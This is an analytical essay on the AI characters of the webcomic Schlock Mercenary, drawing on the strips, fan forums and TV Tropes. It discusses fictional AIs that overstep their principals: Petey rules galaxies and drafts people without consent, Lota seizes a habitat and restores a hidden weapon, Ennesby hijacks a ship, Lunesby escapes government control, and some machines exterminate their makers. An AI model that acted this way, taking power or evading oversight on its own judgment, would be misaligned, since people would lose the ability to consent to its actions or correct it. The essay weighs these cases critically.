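The Pa'anuri damage Petey's power supply, which no ambassador or priest could do. In the 2018 strips, somebody begins to destroy annie plants across the Milky Way with long guns, which fire through wormholes. The U.N.S. officer Captain Sorlie concludes that the Pa'anuri are adjusting their aim with each shot until they hit Petey. In Rockphed's forum thread *Schlock Mercenary VIII* (2018), a reader called factotum thought that Petey's own plants should be easy to pick out, since those that power his cities are huge and regularly spaced. Another reader, smuchmuch, replied that all the targets would blur together from another galaxy. According to the Schlock Mercenary Wiki, Petey moves the cities to secret locations, removes their annie plants and artificial gravity, and spins them to keep people on the floor.

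Then a Pa'anuri warship attacks Othlin, the home of the one-eyed Uniocs. The ship self-destructs and sets off an artificial supernova, leaving no time to move the population. With the permission of one frigate captain, Petey saves about half a trillion people by teraporting their minds into a virtual reality and leaving their bodies behind. In the blunter words of TV Tropes, he has to "kill and digitize hundreds of billions of people". This is probably his easiest intervention to defend, because everyone on the planet would otherwise have died and nobody could have polled them in time. His machines also put many of the bodies into cold storage, and he uses the core generator to shield the planet from the shock wave, so he may have meant to give the Uniocs a way to return.

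The Pa'anuri next hit the core generator. In the strip of 14 June 2019, Petey uses the energy he has left to teraport Tagon and the crew of the *Cynthetic Certainty* to Andromeda. Tagon had already been thinking about such a mission, as TV Tropes notes, but is annoyed that he never got the chance to refuse. Theo had told Petey thirteen years earlier that he ought to ask, but Petey drafts his oldest friends without asking, much as he had drafted the Tohdfraug.

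The comic's most direct account of Petey's rule comes a few months before the end, in the strip of 7 March 2020. Tagon has reached the worldship *Boloceade*, whose inhabitants are extremely old (Tayler's note, 17 February 2020) and call their legislators "ancienators". One ancienator refers to the machine intelligence "ruling your galaxy". Tagon says that Petey doesn't rule it, and Sorlie says that he kind of does. The ancienator points out that Petey controls the greatest power source and advises their societies on "every genuinely important decision they make". Tagon calls this parenting, and Sorlie replies that parenting is "just a word we use when someone rules over children".

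Sorlie has the stronger argument. Parents can justify their authority because children grow up and leave, but Petey's charges include governments that ran their own affairs before he existed, and nobody has said when his authority over them will end. Tagon is right that advising people isn't the same as commanding them, and Petey is by now doing roughly what Theo had asked of him. But Petey's advice reaches every important decision, and he has the power of the core generator to back it up. An outsider who has watched civilisations for a very long time simply calls this "ruling".

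While they talk, Petey is losing. The Pa'anuri have broken through his defences and are destroying his fleet, and calls for help have gone out to the U.N.S., other powers and the ancient peoples beyond the galaxy's rim. The Toughs win before these allies have finished assembling. According to TV Tropes' summary of the April 2020 strips, the Pa'anuri keep backups of their minds in small squid-like creatures, which their ships can read to restore a dead warrior in moments. With some hacking, the ships also accept the goo that Schlock is made of, and they produce a dark-matter Schlock who eats his way through the enemy. Ennesby alters the targeting of the Pa'anuri's great gun so that it destroys itself and everything near it. Other contributors to the site blame the defeat on the Pa'anuri's inexperience of total war. They also suggest that the Pa'anuri may never have been simply evil, but were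 former slaves of beings made of ordinary matter and feared being enslaved again. If so, Petey was right that the Pa'anuri were dangerous but may have misjudged what kind of enemy they were.

The victory also answers a complaint that readers had made for some time. In September 2018 Willie the Duck, another member of Rockphed's thread, called the Toughs "bit players" among insanely rich and powerful beings. In June 2019 a reader on the Sufficient Velocity forum asked what problem a few wisecracking mercenaries could solve that "their superhuman AI best friends" wouldn't already have fixed. Someone else replied that Tayler was exploring exactly this theme. The Toughs do turn out to be necessary, but only after Petey's power is nearly destroyed, and they are in Andromeda only because he put them there.

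Critics have published little about Petey, so most judgments of him come from forums and fan-edited sites. In *Why Yes, We ARE Wrapping Things Up Here*, Tayler discusses his own health and the stories he still hoped to tell, but not whether Petey had been right. One reader in the Straight Dope thread *And the thing is done...Schlock Mercenary ends* found the ending slightly rushed because it skipped Ennesby's takeover of the Andromeda core generator and never explained how Schlock took "the remaining three nodes" from Petey. By that account, Petey ends the story with less than he had, and he is no longer the Toughs' only friend with a galaxy's worth of power.

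Another reader in the same discussion had always felt uneasy about Petey as a god who did what he thought best for everyone, "but only because that was what he chose to do at that time". The reader was surprised to find the idea of Schlock as a god more comforting. Schlock has no more oversight than Petey and has eaten a number of people, so the comfort must come from knowing what he wants. In the first strip of the epilogue, the flesh-and-blood Schlock lies in a tub playing dead because his friends keep pouring his favourite foods into it.

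## Rights, law and danger among the comic's other AIs

Petey settled his own legal status by becoming a government. Most of the comic's other AIs live under rules made by others, who disagree about whether an AI is equipment or a person. In practice, people who know an AI well tend to treat it as a person, but this can change when they want its hardware for something else.

### Ennesby and the mad warship

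According to TV Tropes, Ennesby ran away with the Toughs and more or less hijacked their ship when the crew used him to test a new navigation computer. In the *Schlock Mercenary* strip of 19 July 2000, he fills every computer aboard, and Kevyn wants to move him into a small body. Kevyn says Ennesby would fit "a thousand times over" if he kept only his personality and motor modules. Ennesby refuses because he would lose his simulations, including the satisfactory endings he has written for *The X-Files* and *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*.

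Kevyn tells Ennesby he has no choice, then unplugs the kitchen processors and wipes them. Ennesby screams that he was keeping his compassion and mercy there. He then admits he had already deleted them to make room for ninety years of MTV.

Kevyn has a fair complaint, since a crew can't safely share a ship with an uninvited mind that occupies all its computers. He also means to keep Ennesby alive. But he alone decides which parts count as Ennesby and which are clutter, and he considers nearly all of it clutter. Ennesby can't turn to the police, as a human could if someone proposed to sort their memories this way.

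By the strip of 28 April 2001, the Toughs have acquired Petey's ship, and Tagon wants to wipe its insane mind because he doesn't think they have time to rehabilitate it. Ennesby objects, "It would be murder!" Kevyn takes this as Ennesby's offer to go into the system and act as its therapist. Ennesby then reflects that a wipe might be no worse than putting down a rabid dog or a horse with a broken leg, and Kevyn concludes that Ennesby's "situational ethics switch" is welded to "selfish".

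Ennesby's comparison is weaker than it sounds. People shoot the horse to spare it pain, and the dog because it is dangerous and nobody can cure it. A mad warship is dangerous too, but Tagon's reason for the wipe is that a cure would take too long. Ennesby's first position, which he took when he had nothing to lose by it, was right. The Toughs did cure Petey, so in hindsight the wipe would have destroyed a recoverable mind to save time.

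### Athens and the stored copy

A wipe would matter less if somebody could restore the victim from a copy. In the strip of 9 September 2004, Breya asks Petey for a stored mind to replace Athens, her ship's dead AI, without specifying whose. Any competent mind could run the ship, but Petey remarks that asking him is really tearing her up inside. This could mean that she hopes to get Athens back, or just that she hates owing Petey a favour.

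If the copy is of Athens, it dates from the Fleetmind of 2002, so Breya would have a shipmate with Athens's character but no memory of the two years since that war. The Athens who lived through those years did die, even if it would be natural to call the copy by her name, and the copy would have to learn about the death from Breya.

Tayler's strip leaves the request open. A TV Tropes contributor describes another scene, in which the Fleetmind speaks to an acquaintance named Kerchak as "Athena", apparently the same AI. It does so because Kerchak knew her before she joined and would find her easier to talk to. Something of her therefore seems to have survived inside the larger mind, but Kerchak cannot tell whether he is talking to his friend or to Petey imitating her.

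Biological people face the same problem. Doctors in the comic can regrow a patient from a head, and later many people keep backups of their minds. The law lags behind, judging by a line that TV Tropes quotes from the strip of 1 April 2018: "The dead don't have any rights. Provided they remain dead." Under that rule, whoever holds a dead person's property has a strong reason to prevent that person's resurrection, and the same page describes the victors of one war preparing to start another for this purpose.

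### Lunesby, who had no licence

The comic has a legal way to make an AI. In the strip of 11 November 2002, Kevyn has removed the old "sentient-class" hardware from a ship, put in off-the-shelf processors and bought a licence to grow and register a level-four mind. The scale runs from one to ten and measures how fast an AI thinks, not how sensible it is. He compares the licence to the one people need to become parents, for which they pay a fee and pass a couple of tests. The comparison suggests that the new mind is more like a child than a purchase.

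When Kevyn asks his colleague Thurl whether he has ever grown an AI, Thurl answers, "Not on purpose." He means Lunesby, whom Ennesby created by accident on 7 January 2001. According to Ovalkwiki's *Lunesby*, Ennesby was plugged into a government licence-processing computer on the Moon and was playing with an old module of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist.

Nearly two years later, in the strip of 8 December 2002, the lunar police are holding Schlock and two squadmates for stopping a mugging too forcefully. The three can't post bail until a lawyer takes their statement. The lawyers who arrive are drones, and Schlock keeps eating them because the Toughs are collecting a bounty on them. Ennesby suspects that Lunesby is arranging for the drones to come. Kevyn objects that she would have to be in a lot of systems, and Ennesby suggests she may be in all of them.

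In the strip of 12 July 2009, she hires Schlock to smuggle her out of the Solar System's networks. She says she could have left by herself as recently as two years before, when they didn't seem hostile to "independent machine sapience". She tried to calm the hostility by releasing information, which made matters worse. The authorities have now blocked her escape, and the lines still open to her are too narrow for a mind her size. Schlock must find an empty robot core, wire it secretly into a government system in Marineris D.C. and carry it off with her inside. She warns him that her human friends are targets too. She had hidden one under a false identity, but the authorities found him and shot him out of a cannon.

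Lunesby cites no law that she has broken. As far as the strips show, nobody had licensed or registered her, but that had been true for years before anyone hunted her. A TV Tropes contributor offers a better explanation, describing her as a filing system that wants to give people information, including proof that their government is corrupt. On this account, the officials want to delete her because she knows damaging information and is willing to publish it.

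They have some reason to worry. Any government would object to an unaccountable mind in all its computers, especially one that may have fed lawyers to a friend. But she is asking to leave, which would solve that problem, and they won't let her. According to Ovalkwiki, a group called Shafter's Shifters had smuggled her out by 30 August. She then goes into business with them as an information broker. Schlock had regarded her as an ordinary client from the start and had already included the danger in the price.

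### King Lota of Credomar

Lota begins as a broken tank. In the strip of 12 June 2008, somebody has sabotaged the machinery that catches cargo at Credomar, a huge cylindrical habitat, and Tagon needs a replacement. Kevyn would happily put the tank in a fabber for parts, but Ensign Para Ventura sees that its gravity generator still works at eighty percent and offers to turn it into a longshoreman. Tayler's note introduces the title "Longshoreman of the Apocalypse", from which Lota gets his name.

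By the strip of 28 August 2008, he is a skilled longshoreman who catches crates in bundles of a thousand, but thieves have driven off with three truckloads, or 750 tonnes, of supplies. According to TV Tropes, he takes over because unrest kept spoiling the fair distribution of supplies. He seizes the Stationwaist, the habitat's middle section, and crowns himself king. Nobody had programmed him to want a throne, but he apparently worked out that he needed to control the whole route to get the cargo to the people who need it.

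In the strip of 20 September 2009, the king commissions Kevyn to build a system that can teraport whole city blocks, including their foundations, to a place of his choosing. Two days later, Kevyn decides to use one drive for every thousand square metres. Credomar is sixty kilometres long and six across, so he needs just over a million drives, about one for every twenty-seven of its thirty million people.

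Kevyn sees the danger at once. Safety software stops the drives from working if the destination is defended against teraports, but a king who overrode it would probably turn his subjects into radiation. Lota answers that genocide would be "a gross dereliction" of his duty as Protector and King.

Kevyn takes his doubts to the Reverend Theo in the strip of 4 October 2009. Theo points out that Lota has been able to destroy Credomar ever since he took the Stationwaist. The habitat has eighteen annie plants, each half the size of a battleplate's, and a battleplate has three, so Lota controls about three battleplates' worth of power. If he wanted to kill everyone, he wouldn't need to hire Kevyn to build a worse way of doing it. "Know a tree by the fruit it bears," Theo advises, and Kevyn is surprised to feel at peace.

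Theo's argument is good as far as it goes, because Lota has had the means and the opportunity and has behaved well. But Theo answers only Kevyn's question, which was about the destruction of the city. Neither of them asks what Lota will do with the city once it is empty, though an engineer might have wondered why Lota had specified that some parts of the structure must stay exactly where they were.

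In his note to the strip of 17 February 2015, Tayler explains that Credomar is a city inside a gun. U.N.S. scientists made the gun to fire plasma through a pair of wormholes, one at the muzzle and the other opened at the target. Somebody hijacked and disabled it, and millions of people built the city inside. Lota moves the people out and gets the gun working. In a 2014 strip, Schlock recalls that one of the king's robots called in a beam strike from a great distance.

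Lota defends himself to Kevyn in the strip of 19 December 2009. He says that after every new weapon, a situation eventually arises in which somebody must use it. Kevyn calls this a fallacy. Lota then argues, more convincingly, that the U.N.S. wanted Credomar and might have declared an emergency, claimed the weapon and fired it with the citizens still inside. He puts the chance at "very slight, but still non-zero".

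With thirty million people in the gun's barrel, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing them all would mean thirty thousand expected deaths, which is a strong reason to evacuate. But Lota could have emptied the city and then wrecked the weapon, so the danger didn't justify keeping a working gun. He calls the whole business the lesser of two evils and part of a monarch's job, and Kevyn is right that this doesn't make all of it okay.

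As well as relying on Theo's advice, Kevyn had told Pi, one of the Toughs, to blow Lota up if he heard the words "Bake me a Chupaqueso", according to TV Tropes. A chupaqueso is a fried cheese snack, so nobody would ask for a baked one by mistake. Pi does blow up King Lota, but by accident, and Ennesby congratulates him on inventing "negligent regicide". The explosion comes from mines Pi had designed for use against improvised armour.

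Lota seems to survive the explosion. In his 2015 note, Tayler describes the weapon itself as sentient and says that it has chosen the name LOTA. Fans treat it as the same person, now the "LongGUNNER of the Apocalypse", although Tayler's wording would also fit a new mind that took the old king's name. If the fans are right, Lota, like Petey, did not depend on the body that Kevyn's precaution targeted. In the 2014 strip, Sorlie believes the official history, in which the U.N.S. rescued the people of Credomar from a "crazy, robot king", and Schlock tells her that the Toughs evacuated them.

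### A trial over a person who did not yet exist

The strip of 6 December 2015 comes closest to a general rule. A legislator, Councilor Niadi, sues to stop an operation called a foil meld on "the librarian we found". Tayler doesn't explain in the strip what the librarian is, or whether it was ever a machine. But both sides agree that the operation will produce a new person, so the case is about the legal rights of a mind that somebody makes on purpose.

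Niadi argues that it is immoral to create people without first securing legal protection for them. Ennesby, the AI appearing for the defence, replies that the new person will obviously have full protection. Chief Justice Massey Reynstein, the Toughs' own lawyer, immediately rules that whoever emerges will be a "sophont", a being with full individual rights, and orders the council to rewrite any law that conflicts with this. Captain Murtaugh asks whether he has just staged a trial to set a precedent. He says they have set more than one, and another may be that an AI argued the case.

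The court is hardly impartial. According to TV Tropes, Massey became Supreme Justice because he mistakenly filled a blank in the constitution with his own name, and the council signed it anyway. But his ruling does answer Niadi's objection, because it gives rights to the person made before anybody can claim to own them, whereas Kevyn's 2002 licence regulated the maker. The ruling binds only one small state, and to help Lunesby it would have had to apply in the Solar System six years earlier.

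### Minds that turned on their makers

Some of the comic's AIs are as dangerous as the authorities fear. The Toughs meet a group of machines that "cleansed" themselves of their makers about 15,000 years earlier and are disgusted to be talking to meat. The machines are also rather stupid, and TV Tropes suggests that a species careless enough to build AIs without safeguards would build stupid ones too.

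The Pa'anuri are a much larger case. In the strip of 30 December 2012, Tagon assumes that Oisri, an ancient object, was a prison for one of them. Petey disagrees. He thinks the creature inside may have been young, and that Oisri is "a machine for creating one". The comic itself therefore raises the idea that Pa'anuri could be manufactured, though only as Petey's analysis.

The rest of the story comes from TV Tropes. An earlier civilisation made the first Pa'anuri as working parts of "world forges", machines for extremely advanced manufacturing, and the parts rebelled. Petey later makes new Pa'anuri for the same purpose and takes great care that they lack sentience.

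If that is right, Petey has found a better answer than the Ob'enn did. They built a mind and then tried to make it obey, as Petey knows from experience. A component with no mind can't resent its work and doesn't need to be freed, but it is hard to know that a component has no mind. Lunesby came from a toy program and a licensing computer, and Lota from a tank that Kevyn wanted to scrap, so the comic's engineers have a poor record of predicting what will become a person. The earlier forge-builders may also have thought they were making parts. Petey is probably far cleverer than they were, but he needs the forges to work, and that could bias his judgment.

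### Grounds for trust

Schlock trusts Lunesby because she is a paying client and more or less a friend's daughter. Theo trusts Lota because of his record. Kevyn trusts Lota enough to build him a million teraports, but keeps a bomb in reserve. The Solar System's authorities don't trust Lunesby. They seem to object mainly to her independence, which also allows her to tell the truth about them. All of these people judge an AI by what it has done and whom it answers to, rather than by what kind of machine it is.

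Fans have offered purpose as another ground. A contributor to TV Tropes argues that the comic's AIs become helpful once they have enough resources, because they keep wanting to do their original jobs: Lunesby files information, Petey makes war for the benefit of his creators, and Lota moves cargo. This theory explains why Lota would evacuate a city that no longer needed him as king, but it can be made to fit almost anything. For example, when Lota takes up the gun, the same contributor says he has gone back to being a tank, and that the meat-hating machines don't count because they weren't powerful enough to reach the right conclusions.

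Theo's test, to judge the tree by its fruit, holds up better, but it assumes that an AI's character doesn't change. Tagii, another AI who served the Toughs, went mad very quickly after an unplanned disconnection and announced the killing of "about fifty thousand complete strangers". Tagii complained of being alone with the people who were left, and hated all of them. A station's maintenance AI also went mad after millennia of isolation and nearly killed its first visitors. Petey himself had been a reliable warship until the mutiny. Their crews could have learned very little from a good record about how these AIs would act once somebody cut them off or gave them an order they couldn't accept.
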